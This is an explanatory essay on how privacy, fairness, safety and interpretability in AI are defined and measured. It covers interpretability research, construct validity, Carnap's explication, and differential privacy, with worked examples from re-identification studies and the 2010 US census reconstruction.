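# Defining privacy, fairness, safety and interpretability in AI

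## What it takes to turn a loosely used word into a definition

People want more from an AI system than correct answers. A hospital wants a diagnostic model to keep patient records private, a regulator wants a credit model to treat applicants fairly, and passengers want a self-driving car to be safe. Many of them also want the system to be interpretable, which roughly means that a person can understand how it works. These additional properties are called criteria. Accuracy is fairly easy to state because one can count the right answers on a set of test cases. The words for the criteria, however, come from ordinary language, and two people who both ask for a fair system may want things that no system can deliver together.

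A formal definition, as the term is used here, states a property exactly enough that someone can prove or test whether a system has it. Privacy has had a mathematical definition since 2006, called differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any output of a computation. Fairness has several definitions, some of which conflict. Researchers have proposed many definitions of safety and interpretability but have not agreed on one for either.

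### Interpretability as a fallback

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) described how people ask for interpretability when they cannot fully specify what counts as safe or fair. Nobody can list every test that a semi-autonomous car would have to pass to count as safe, or every hidden correlation through which a credit score might discriminate. The idea is that if the system can explain its reasoning, a person can judge whether that reasoning is safe or fair.

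Interpretability is no better defined than the words it stands in for. Doshi-Velez and Kim found two common approaches in the research of the time. Some researchers showed that a system was useful in some application and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as linear models with few inputs or lists of if-then rules, and then looked for the best model within that class. Both approaches are reasonable up to a point, but they don't settle some simple comparisons, such as whether a model that uses five input features is easier to understand than one that compares each new case with five stored examples. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...". They based this on a dictionary entry, and they concede that explanation has no formal definition.

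Doshi-Velez and Kim base their case for formalising "interpretability" on privacy and fairness. Researchers in those two areas had written down exact criteria, and Doshi-Velez and Kim say rigorous research then flourished without relying on interpretability. This is plausible, but they offer it in a single sentence with a few citations and do not compare fields that formalised early with fields that did not. They also waver on fairness, which they use a few paragraphs later as an example of a notion that may be too abstract to encode completely.

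They also explain when a missing definition does harm, by separating uncertainty from incompleteness. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and reason with it. Incompleteness means that the problem statement leaves something out, and the resulting bias is unquantified. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 12% of a group of borrowers will default, give or take three points. More data will narrow that margin, but no amount will reveal that the bank forgot to ask whether the model penalises people for where they grew up.

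Doshi-Velez and Kim list five situations of this kind. A scientist wants knowledge but cannot say in advance what would count as knowledge. A safety engineer cannot enumerate the ways a complex system might fail. A lender wants to avoid discrimination that it has not yet thought of. A clinical system optimises cholesterol and ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment. Finally, two goals, such as privacy and prediction quality, can compete even when both are exactly specified, and someone has to decide between them case by case. In other settings nobody needs an explanation. Machines sort letters by postcode without one, and people accept this because errors do little harm or because long use has shown that the system works.

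### The same gap in 2026

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, found that explainability research is still short of definitions. They checked 617 papers on the subject, from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, against the same twenty yes-or-no questions. About 77% of the papers had a new method as their main contribution. Only 11% included a claim to define interpretability or explainability mathematically, and 11% included a claim to have run a study with human users. A claim to have tested faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches the way the model really produced its output, appeared in 56%. But researchers have several tests of faithfulness, and a method can pass one and fail another.

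A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the papers. To check its answers, the authors drew 25 paper-question pairs at random and answered them by hand, agreeing with the model on 22 (88%). This is a weak check because such a small sample is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The sample also covers twenty different questions, so it provides almost no evidence about the model's accuracy on any one of them. If the model wrongly answered yes for one paper in nine on the question about definitions, that error alone could produce the 11%.

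So the exact percentages deserve little weight. The general pattern is more reliable, because the gap between new methods (77% of papers) and definitions (11%) is large and recurs at every conference in the sample. New methods ranged from 75% to 80% of papers, and definitions from 7% to 16%. Definitions were even rarer in 2025 papers from a computer-vision conference (none) and a language-processing conference (about 4%), which were classified using the same procedure. User studies were somewhat more common at these two conferences than in the main sample, at just under 20%.

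The authors then surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, most of them academics, who had worked with explanation methods. Fifteen had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because the results matched their expectations. Yet fifteen said the methods had helped them significantly, and another eleven said moderately. The authors note that people who found the methods useful may have been more willing to answer. Both sets of answers could be accurate, since a rough tool can still help someone find a bug, but people who cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one cannot easily judge how much the explanation helped.

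Deep learning also grew by trial and error while theory trailed behind, so one could conclude that none of this matters much. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning researchers could see which tricks worked because predictions improved on shared benchmarks, and that explainability has no comparable signal of progress. If they are right, the field most needs a trustworthy measure of progress, and theorems could come later, as they did for deep learning.

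### From an idea to a number

Social scientists have decades of practice at measuring things that nobody can observe directly, such as political ideology or social class. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought their methods to computing. They call the abstract thing a construct and the procedure that gives it a value an operationalisation. Even height involves some assumptions. Write $h$ for a person's true height and $\hat{h}_n$ for the $n$-th reading from a ruler:

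$$\hat{h}_n = h + \varepsilon_n$$

Here $\varepsilon_n$ is the error in that reading. The mean of many readings approaches $h$ if the errors average out to zero. Errors in heights taken from dating profiles don't, because people there overstate their height, men more than women, so more data brings the average closer to the wrong answer. Standing height, even measured perfectly, may also be the wrong quantity for designing a kitchen for someone who uses a wheelchair.

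When a construct is harder to measure directly, researchers use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. Jacobs and Wallach describe models that American health systems use to choose patients for programmes of extra care. The designers wanted to find the people who would benefit most. They assumed these were the people with the greatest care needs, and many of the models estimated need by predicting future spending on care from past spending. But spending depends on access to care as well as health, so a model could predict spending perfectly and still choose the wrong patients. When Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model, Black patients made up only 18% of those it selected, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not in similar health.

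*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to locate this kind of mistake. Adapting work by the political scientists Adcock and Collier, it divides the process of turning a word into a number into four levels. Its running example is measuring how much text demeaning social groups a chatbot produces. The table shows the hospital case alongside this example.

| Level | Demeaning text | Extra care for patients |
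|---|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people mean by the word | Any text that demeans any social group | Who would benefit most from the programme |
| Systematised concept: an explicit definition, tied to things one can observe | Occurrences of listed language patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, for a few chosen groups | The patients with the greatest care needs |
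| Measuring instrument: the procedure that produces values | Trained annotators, written guidelines and a rule for adding up | A model that predicts future spending from past spending |
| Measurement: the value itself | A total for each output | One patient's predicted spending |

In the hospital case, the problem arose between the second level and the third. The definition in terms of need was defensible, though arguably still too loose to count as fully systematised, but the instrument measured something other than need.

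For demeaning text the second level is explicit enough to write as a formula. If $n_k(y)$ is the number of times pattern $k$ occurs in output $y$, the score of that output is

$$D(y) = \sum_k n_k(y)$$

and the score of a set of outputs is the sum of their scores. Written this way, the definition is open to anyone's objections. It gives a comparison with a disease the same weight as a comparison with a chair, which somebody may want to dispute. A disabled reader may notice that the list omits a pattern she meets often, people calling her "inspirational". She needs no programming to say so. She would have a much harder time if the only statement of the concept were a trained classifier.

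Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the first level straight to the third. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, give a general description of a stereotype and rely on crowdworkers to apply it. The workers may disagree about whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, so it is hard to say what the scores measure. Anyone testing whether a model repeats its training data has to make similar choices, such as whether a match of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) is enough or whether it takes 50, and whether a translation counts. These decisions change what the score means and bear on disputes over privacy and copyright.

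Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to. Jacobs and Wallach list seven kinds of evidence for it. A measure has face validity if its results look plausible, and content validity if its definition covers the whole concept and nothing else. It has convergent validity if it agrees with trusted measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it differs from measures of other things, so a score for demeaning text that merely tracked hostile text would be suspect. It has predictive validity if it helps predict related facts that did not go into it, and hypothesis validity if it fits what people already know about the concept. Consequential validity concerns what happens once people act on the numbers. If a company used the demeaning-text score to suppress outputs, it might also silence members of the demeaned groups who wanted help writing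 about their own lives.

A measure also has to be repeatable before it is worth asking whether it is valid. Jacobs and Wallach cite an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next under a statistical model of teacher effectiveness. They treat validity as a matter of degree that has to be argued for, so no single test can establish that a measure is valid. Few people who evaluate AI systems do this work, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, describes construct validity as still getting limited attention.

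### Carnap's four tests

Validity evidence shows whether a number fits a concept, but it is less help in choosing an exact concept in the first place. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked on that problem in the 1940s and 1950s. He used the term "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with an exact one, and he proposed testing the new concept for similarity to the old one, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

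The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* illustrates the method with the word "planet". In 2006 the International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass to be nearly round and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. The ruling kept eight of the nine familiar planets and dropped Pluto. Carnap's similarity requirement allows such losses. Biologists had earlier improved zoology by excluding whales from the definition of "fish".

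Carnap left exactness somewhat open but liked Arne Naess's proposal that one expression is more precise than another if its admissible readings are some, but not all, of the other's. A concept is fruitful if it appears in many general statements, meaning laws in the sciences or theorems in mathematics. Simplicity matters least and decides between candidates that do equally well on the other criteria. In these terms, Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument from privacy and fairness is an argument from fruitfulness. It has little bearing on similarity, and a definition can generate theorems for years while drifting away from what people were worried about.

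Carnap's own work on "confirmation" shows what exactness can bring to light. Scientists say that evidence $E$ confirms a hypothesis $H$. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap explains, he split the word in two:

$$P(H \mid E) > t \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(H \mid E) > P(H)$$

Under the first reading, evidence confirms a hypothesis if the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence is above some threshold $t$. Under the second, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more likely than before. Suppose a positive test raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 1% to 20%. The test confirms the disease in the second sense but, with a threshold of 50%, not in the first. Before philosophers separated the two readings, they could combine plausible-looking assumptions, some true of one reading and some of the other,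 and derive the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. Carnap thought several exact concepts could replace one vague word, each for its own purpose, so he did not consider either reading the correct one.

Peter Strawson objected that to replace an ordinary concept with a scientific one is "to change the subject", because a philosopher puzzled by an everyday word gets an answer about a different word. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems exist only because ordinary language is vague, so nothing is lost when an exact language makes them disappear. That reply may be adequate for a paradox about confirmation, but it works less well when the vague word stands for a real grievance. For example, a sick patient overlooked by a cost model still has a complaint, however "need" is redefined.

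### Five questions for a definition

Carnap's tests and the evidence for construct validity suggest five questions to put to any proposed definition of privacy, fairness, safety or interpretability.

1. What object does it apply to? "Private" could describe a data set, an algorithm or a company. Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that explainability is not a property of a model alone, since an explanation has to suit the person who uses it. A definition that leaves the person out is then about something else.

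2. What quantity does it state? Carnap observed that scientific concepts often move from a label ("warm") to a ranking ("warmer than") to a number (25 degrees). Many claims that a model is interpretable are still at the first stage.

3. How does anyone check it? Mathematicians can prove some properties from the design of a system. Others need a test on sample data or an experiment with people, and Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of interpretability by how closely they involve real users and real tasks. A proof holds only under its assumptions, and a test covers only the cases that somebody tried.

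4. Do guarantees combine? Engineers build systems out of parts and run them many times over. The scores for demeaning text add up across outputs by construction. Understanding may not add up in the same way, since a person who can follow each of a thousand rules may still have no idea what the whole list will do.

5. Does the number track the original concern? Moshkovitz and colleagues praise counterfactual explanations for their clear objective, which is to find the smallest change to an input that would alter the model's decision. The objective is exact and a computer can check it. Such an explanation can also be true of the model and useless to the person who receives it, as when a rejected borrower learns that the bank would have approved her if she were ten years younger.

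## Privacy: how differential privacy defines it

A data set with the names removed can still identify people through its remaining columns. Defining a private data set as one without names therefore fails, although it is most people's first idea and is easy to check. Hospitals, statistical agencies and companies have long relied on this definition when releasing data. They delete names, addresses and account numbers and publish the rest, assuming that nobody can tell whose record is whose.

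### Removing the names

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, used 1990 US census counts to estimate that 216 million of 248 million people, or 87%, shared their five-digit ZIP code, sex and date of birth with nobody else. Many hospital data sets included these three items, and voter lists included them alongside people's names. Sweeney bought the list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which covered 54,805 voters, for twenty dollars. Five ZIP codes, two sexes and a century of birthdays allow 365,000 combinations, so most of those voters probably had a combination to themselves. Anyone who matched the two sources could put names to diagnoses. Such a match exposed the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts, as Dwork and Roth (2014) recount in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*.

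The 87% figure is probably too high. Golle (2006) repeated the calculation in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the gap, but suspected that it was partly due to the 1990 data, which gave ages within each ZIP code only in five-year bands. Even 61% is a majority of the population, so removing names is still not enough to make people unidentifiable.

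Netflix had the same problem after it released about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers in October 2006, for a contest to improve its recommendations. It told customers that they probably could not identify even their own records. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) simulated an attacker who knew a few of a subscriber's ratings and their approximate dates. With eight ratings and dates accurate to within 14 days, the attacker could single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong. For 68% of the records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. Narayanan and Shmatikov also matched public ratings on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) to the Netflix records of known users, whose full viewing histories revealed their apparent political preferences.

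### Hiding in a group

Golle's figures also suggest that publishing less precise data would make people harder to identify. Giving only the year of birth instead of the full date cuts the share of people who are unique by ZIP code, sex and birth from 63% to 0.2%. Sweeney turned this kind of blurring into a rule called k-anonymity. The publisher decides which columns an outsider might know, such as age and ZIP code, then makes them coarser until every record matches at least $k-1$ others in all of them. The sensitive column, such as the diagnosis, stays unchanged.

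*Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives an invented example in which two hospitals both follow the rule. Alice, who is 28 and lives in ZIP code 13012, has visited both. Her employer knows this and looks for her in the two releases.

| Release | The group Alice falls into | Diagnoses in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, k = 4 | ZIP code starting 130, under 30 | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection, viral infection |
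| Hospital B, k = 6 | ZIP code starting 130, under 35 | AIDS, tuberculosis, tuberculosis, flu, cancer, cancer |

Only AIDS appears in both rows, so the employer now knows Alice's diagnosis. Hospital A's release alone exposes some patients. In one group, all four patients are in their thirties and have cancer, so anyone who knows that a 35-year-old neighbour went to hospital A learns that the neighbour has cancer.

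Ganta and colleagues tested how often two releases give someone away. They took two collections of census records and drew two samples from each, with 5,000 people in common. They made each sample k-anonymous separately, with k = 5, and treated occupation as the secret. Comparing the samples revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in one collection and about 60% in the other. Two stricter variants of k-anonymity also leaked information, but less. The experiment assumed that an attacker can always tell which group a person belongs to, so a real attacker might do somewhat worse. Ganta and colleagues also point out that these methods were not designed for independent releases. But a hospital can't control what other hospitals publish, so it can't promise Alice that its release will be the only one that includes her.

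The rule is also hard to apply to data like Netflix's, because it requires separating the columns that outsiders might know from the columns that are secret. Any film could belong in either group, depending on whom the subscriber has told about it.

Publishing only totals does little to protect individuals' privacy. Dwork and Roth describe an attacker who asks a medical database how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Both answers cover large groups, but the difference between them shows whether X has the trait.

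### A property of the computation

*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) defines privacy as a property of the computation that produces the published data. Under name removal and k-anonymity, privacy depends instead on what the data look like. A published count of 412 looks the same whether a hospital reported the exact total or first added a random number to it, but Alice gets any protection only if the hospital added the random number.

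Their definition, which soon became known as differential privacy, compares two data sets that are identical except that one contains Alice's record and the other does not. If the computation would give any particular result with nearly the same probability in both cases, then the result can reveal very little that depends on her record. In its most widely used form, a computation $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

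$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for every pair of neighbouring data sets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs.

Neighbouring data sets differ in one person's record. Some researchers mean that one data set has an extra record, and others mean that one record has been replaced with another. This matters when comparing budgets, because replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, which can double the budget $M$ needs. $S$ can be any collection of results, such as "a count above 400". $\Pr$ is a probability over the random choices inside $M$, so the definition needs no assumption about where the data came from or what an attacker already knows.

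The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities through the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$, where $e$ is about 2.718. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the output cannot depend on the data. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the probabilities can differ by a factor of about 1.1, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ by a factor of about 2.7. $D$ and $D'$ can swap places, so the limit applies in both directions.

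No exact count can satisfy this definition. If 400 patients including Alice have a disease, the computation returns 400 with certainty, and without her it returns 399. Removing her drops the probability of the answer 400 from one to zero, which no finite $\varepsilon$ allows when $\delta$ is zero. A computation without randomness can satisfy the definition only if its output doesn't depend on the data.

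The 2006 definition had no $\delta$. Researchers added it later as a small allowance for outcomes that break the ratio limit, because some useful methods cannot meet the stricter version. The value of $\delta$ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the database. Suppose a database holds a million people's records and a program publishes one complete record, chosen at random. Changing Alice's record changes the probability of any result by at most one in a million, so the program satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.000001$, even though it exposes somebody completely every time it runs.

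The usual ways of scoring an attack can miss a failure that exposes one person's record. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (de Fondeville, 2026) examines a program that sometimes publishes one person's record and otherwise returns a fixed value. An attacker who tries to tell whether a given person is in the data may do little better than chance on average, even though the program fully exposes the person whose record it publishes.

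### Two coins

Randomised response is a method for asking survey questions about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. It dates from 1965, long before differential privacy was defined, but it meets the definition. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever evaded tax. Each respondent tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the respondent tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

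A tax evader says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. An honest taxpayer says "yes" only after tails and then heads, which has probability 1/4. The evader is therefore three times as likely to say "yes", and the honest taxpayer is three times as likely to say "no". So $e^{\varepsilon} = 3$, $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, or about 1.10, and $\delta$ is zero.

The researchers can still estimate how common tax evasion is. If the true share of evaders is $p$, the expected share of "yes" answers is

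$$\tfrac{3}{4}p + \tfrac{1}{4}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{p}{2}$$

If 40% of respondents say "yes", the estimate of $p$ is 30%.

A single "yes" reveals little about the person who gave it. Suppose a tax inspector thinks there is a 1% chance that a respondent is an evader, which is odds of 1 to 99. A "yes" triples the odds to 3 to 99, which raises the probability to about 2.9%. If the respondent answers again with fresh coin tosses and says "yes" again, the odds become 9 to 99 and the probability about 8.3%. Ten "yes" answers in a row would raise it to 99.8%, so the protection weakens as the same person answers more times.

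The inspector's final belief also depends on their initial belief. Someone who began at 50% would be at 75% after one "yes". The definition limits how far an answer can move a belief, but a belief that starts high can still end up very high.

### Adding noise to a total

In randomised response every person adds noise, and most of it is unnecessary if people are willing to trust a central body with their true answers. That body can compute the exact total and add noise to it once. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues showed how much it needs. They defined the sensitivity of a function $f$ as the most that one person's record can change its value:

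$$\Delta = \max_{D, D'} |f(D) - f(D')|$$

Here the maximum runs over all neighbouring data sets. For a count, $\Delta$ is 1. For a sum of incomes in which the agency caps each income at $200,000, it is 200,000 under the version that adds or removes a record. The Laplace mechanism then publishes

$$M(D) = f(D) + Y, \qquad Y \sim \text{Lap}(\Delta/\varepsilon)$$

where $\text{Lap}(\lambda)$ is a distribution with density $\frac{1}{2\lambda}e^{-|y|/\lambda}$. The density is highest at zero and falls by the same factor with every step away from it. Taking Alice out of the data shifts the whole curve by at most $\Delta$, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$. Setting $\lambda = \Delta/\varepsilon$ makes this factor exactly $e^{\varepsilon}$.

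Adding Laplace noise to the true total gives a much more accurate count than the two-coin survey does with the same budget. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people have evaded tax and the budget is $\ln 3$. The survey's estimate would typically be off by about 27 people (one standard deviation), while the Laplace noise has a standard deviation of only 1.3 people. The noise does not grow with the data set, so it would hardly matter on a count of 300,000. A table with a thousand cells needs no more noise in each cell than a table with ten, provided that each person appears in only one cell. The mechanism gave statisticians a general method, since they can work out how much noise to add from the question and the budget before looking at any data.

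### Budgets that add up

Each of the two answers in the coin survey tripled the inspector's odds. Because the ratios multiply, the budgets in the exponents add, so two computations with budgets $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ together use a budget of at most $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$. In an expanded journal version of the paper, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016) prove that this bound holds even if an analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

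This result, known as composition, applies to two hospitals with overlapping patients. If each publishes statistics with a privacy budget of $\varepsilon$, without consulting the other, Alice's total privacy loss is at most $2\varepsilon$. The k-anonymous hospitals could not guarantee her any such limit. Composition also lets an engineer build a complicated analysis from simple private steps and bound its privacy loss by adding up theirs. A data holder can set a total in advance and stop answering queries once it is reached. By the same reasoning, a computation that protects one person at $\varepsilon$ protects a household of five, taken together, at $5\varepsilon$.

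Differential privacy is immune to post-processing, which means that the guarantee stays just as strong whatever anyone does with the output, as long as they do not go back to the original data. Suppose somebody applies a function $g$ to the output of $M$. The result lands in a set $T$ exactly when the output of $M$ lies in the set of values that $g$ sends into $T$, and the inequality already covers every set of outputs. Here $g$ might round negative counts up to zero, or it might be a future attack using data that do not exist yet. The k-anonymity rule depends on the publisher's guess about what outsiders know, and immunity to post-processing removes the need for that guess. Dwork and Roth note that if Netflix had used a differentially private method, IMDb would have been no more useful against the subscribers in the data set than against people outside it.

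Differential privacy can also be read as a limit on detective work. Imagine an attacker who sees the output and has to decide whether Alice's record was in the data. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of a false alarm when her record was absent and $1-\beta$ the chance of detecting it when it was present. Whatever test the attacker uses,

$$1 - \beta \le e^{\varepsilon}\alpha + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, $\delta = 0$ and a false-alarm rate of 5%, no attacker can detect her more than 15% of the time, however much computing power they have. This hypothesis-testing reading gives $\varepsilon$ a meaning that statisticians already understand, and it gives auditors a limit to test. If an auditor's attack beats the limit for the $\varepsilon$ a company has announced, the company's software must be leaking more than it should. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*,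 reports that such audits have recently become more precise and efficient. An audit can only put a lower bound on the true $\varepsilon$, so software that passes may still have an undiscovered flaw.

### What the definition leaves out

Differential privacy limits the harm that comes from taking part in a study. Suppose a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer. Alice smokes, and her insurer reads the study and raises her premiums. She is worse off, and the insurer knows more about her health than it did before. Dwork and Roth do not count this as a breach of privacy, because the same thing would have happened if she had stayed out of the study. Preventing this kind of harm would require stopping researchers from learning facts about the population, which is the purpose of most studies.

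This is a defensible place to draw the line, and de Fondeville notes that data protection law draws a similar one, since it governs the handling of collected data. But the definition covers less than the ordinary word "privacy" does. A company could satisfy it fully with data that it should not have collected. Cyffers, who defends differential privacy, brings in the theory of contextual integrity, in which the privacy of an information flow depends on the sender, the subject, the recipient, the type of information and the conditions under which the sender shares it. People feel wronged when something they shared in one setting turns up in another, even if it was never secret. Cyffers accepts that no single number can capture all of this.

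### Choosing ε

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues described $\varepsilon$ as "a parameter chosen by policy" but did not say what the policy should be. The question became urgent as organisations such as the US Census Bureau (for the 2020 census) and Google (for its language model VaultGemma) adopted the definition. The table shows the worst case that different values of $\varepsilon$ allow for a single attacker when $\delta$ is zero.

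| ε | Odds can grow by a factor of | A 1% suspicion can reach | A 50% suspicion can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1.10 (two coins) | 3 | 2.9% | 75% |
| 3 | 20 | 17% | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% |

Smaller budgets protect privacy better but reduce accuracy. Cyffers cites results on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, where the best ordinary models score around 90% and a fully private model with a budget of 8 scores 39.2%. The private model is less than half as accurate, even though a budget of 8 guarantees almost no privacy in the worst case.

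Researchers have criticized the choice of $\varepsilon$ for years. *Small Count Privacy and Large Count Utility in Data Publishing* (2012) objected that the suggested values ran from 0.01 to $\ln 3$, and that even $\ln 3$ could leave an observer 75% sure that a particular person was in the data. *Differential Privacy* (2014), which proposes an economic method for choosing $\varepsilon$, found that experimenters had picked values from 0.01 to 7 "with little justification". *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) makes the strongest criticism, calling the choice "unfalsifiable and indeterminate". A researcher can show that a value fails to stop a particular attack on particular data, but it is hard to say what would show that it is wrong in general.

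Auditors already test whether programs meet their stated $\varepsilon$, so part of that complaint is too strong. But no experiment can show whether the stated $\varepsilon$ is good enough.

Cyffers replies that this second question is hard for every method because privacy risks are hard to judge in context. People were confident that removing names made data private, and they were wrong. They are also bad with probabilities, and many do not see that 1 in 10 and 10 in 100 are the same chance. She compares the privacy budget with accuracy. Most users could not say how accurate a medical classifier needs to be, but nobody concludes that researchers should stop reporting accuracy. She worries that the slogan "no one knows how to set ε" leads organisations towards methods that seem easier only because they leave the risk unstated.

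Recent attempts to make the choice easier tend to support her view. In *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy*, Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) ask a data holder how much taking part in a data set may raise an attacker's odds of learning something sensitive, then calculate a budget from the answer. In their example, the agency is strictest about an attacker who starts with the same odds for a person whether or not that person took part, and it lets those odds no more than double. Under the version of the definition that adds or removes a record, changing one person's diagnosis takes two steps, so the agency needs $e^{2\varepsilon} \le 2$, which gives an $\varepsilon$ of at most about 0.35. The calculation is easy, but deciding that doubling is acceptable and tripling is not takes a judgement about patients and harms that mathematics cannot supply. De Fondeville calls the acceptable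 level of risk a socio-political decision and warns that lists of other organisations' budgets are a poor guide, because so much depends on the data and on who will see the results.

Cyffers is less convincing when she says that the field already has enough guidance. A year later, Pathiraja and Reiter still find no standard approach. They note that researchers recommend budgets below 1 but that people use larger ones in practice. Cyffers argues that larger budgets can be safer than they look. Her example is a version of randomised response in which people report their favourite of 3,790 emoji. At $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, the reported emoji is wrong 99.92% of the time. The budget has to rise to about 9.3 before people report the truth 75% of the time, as they do with two coins.

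That comparison works only if the attacker starts with no idea of Alice's favourite emoji. Suppose a colleague has already narrowed it down to two. At a budget of 9.3, Alice's report will be true three times out of four, and a true report will move the colleague's odds from even to more than 11,000 to 1. Differential privacy was attractive because it did not depend on what an attacker knew, but the case for large budgets does depend on that. Cyffers also points to experiments in which large budgets protected well against realistic attacks, and says researchers do not yet understand why.

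Cyffers also worries about what happens when researchers compete to report the smallest privacy budget, $\varepsilon$. She cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Researchers can lower $\varepsilon$ by changing what counts as private, much as governments have lowered unemployment figures by changing who counts as unemployed. Some train a model on public data first and count only the final stage of training toward the budget, although the public data may overlap with the private data. Others protect only the label, such as whether someone clicked on an advertisement, and treat everything else about the person as public. If the resulting model predicts clicks well, those other facts must reveal a good deal about the label. Cyffers adds that a model built to predict what it is supposed to hide cannot be both accurate and private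 under any definition.

The budget can even fall without any change to the algorithm. Suppose 10,000 phones train a model together, and each adds noise to its updates before sending them to a server. The budget might be 8 when measured on what each phone sends, but roughly 8 divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.08, when measured on the combined model that the server releases. Both numbers can be correct, but the second assumes that everyone trusts the server. Cyffers therefore wants readers to check what a budget covers, and for how long, before they look at its size. Her example is Apple's first use of differential privacy, which advertised a budget of 1 but allowed 16 per day, or 112 per week by simple addition.

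## Differential privacy in use: the US census and a language model

The US Census Bureau must give states finely detailed counts for drawing voting districts, but Title 13 of the US Code forbids any publication "whereby the data furnished by any particular establishment or individual" can be identified. The law does not specify how hard identification has to be, so the Bureau has had to set its own standard, which has changed over time.

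*Differential Perspectives* (boyd and Sarathy, 2026) recounts that until 1840, US marshals posted census returns in the town square so that neighbours could correct them. The government then closed the records, and in 1970 the Census Bureau began withholding whole tables that might expose someone, which left little to publish about small areas. In 1990, under pressure to release figures for every census block (the smallest unit, often a single city block), the Bureau turned to swapping, which exchanges unusual households with others nearby before the tables are made. The Bureau kept the details secret because they would have helped an attacker, so users could not tell how far swapping had distorted the figures.

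### Rebuilding the 2010 census from its tables

Every published table limits what the individual records can be, and enough tables can determine them exactly. Suppose a block has three residents. One table shows a man under 65, a woman under 65 and a woman over 65. Another shows a Black man and two white women. Neither table gives age, sex and race together, but anyone who reads both can reconstruct all three records.

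According to *Differential Privacy and the 2020 Decennial Census* (Hawes, 2020), the Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, which covered about 309 million people. That is nearly 500 statistics per person. A team under John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, used some of these tables to reconstruct a record of every resident's census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. The team compared these records with the confidential originals and found exact matches for 46% of the population, The Markup reported.

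The team then looked for the reconstructed people in commercial databases, which include names. According to Digital Trends, the names they attached were right 38% of the time, and the correct ones covered 17% of the population, or more than 52 million people. An outside attacker would not have known which names were right. Abowd said that finding out would have meant calling people or visiting their homes.

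The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022) that the experiment had no control group. They generated fictional people with random ages and sexes and found that about 53% matched somebody on the same block. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be right about 78% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 41%, so guessing this way would be nearly as accurate as the Bureau's reconstruction, at 46%.

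This is a strong objection to the headline figures. If someone guesses that a resident is white because the block is mostly white, they are using a fact about the block, and differential privacy does not count that as a leak either.

Abowd and colleagues replied in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023) by looking at people whose race and ethnicity differed from those of most of their neighbours. Guessing the most common answer is always wrong for these people. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could confirm from the published tables alone that the reconstruction was perfect. Within those blocks, the team inferred the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from most of their neighbours, with 95% accuracy.

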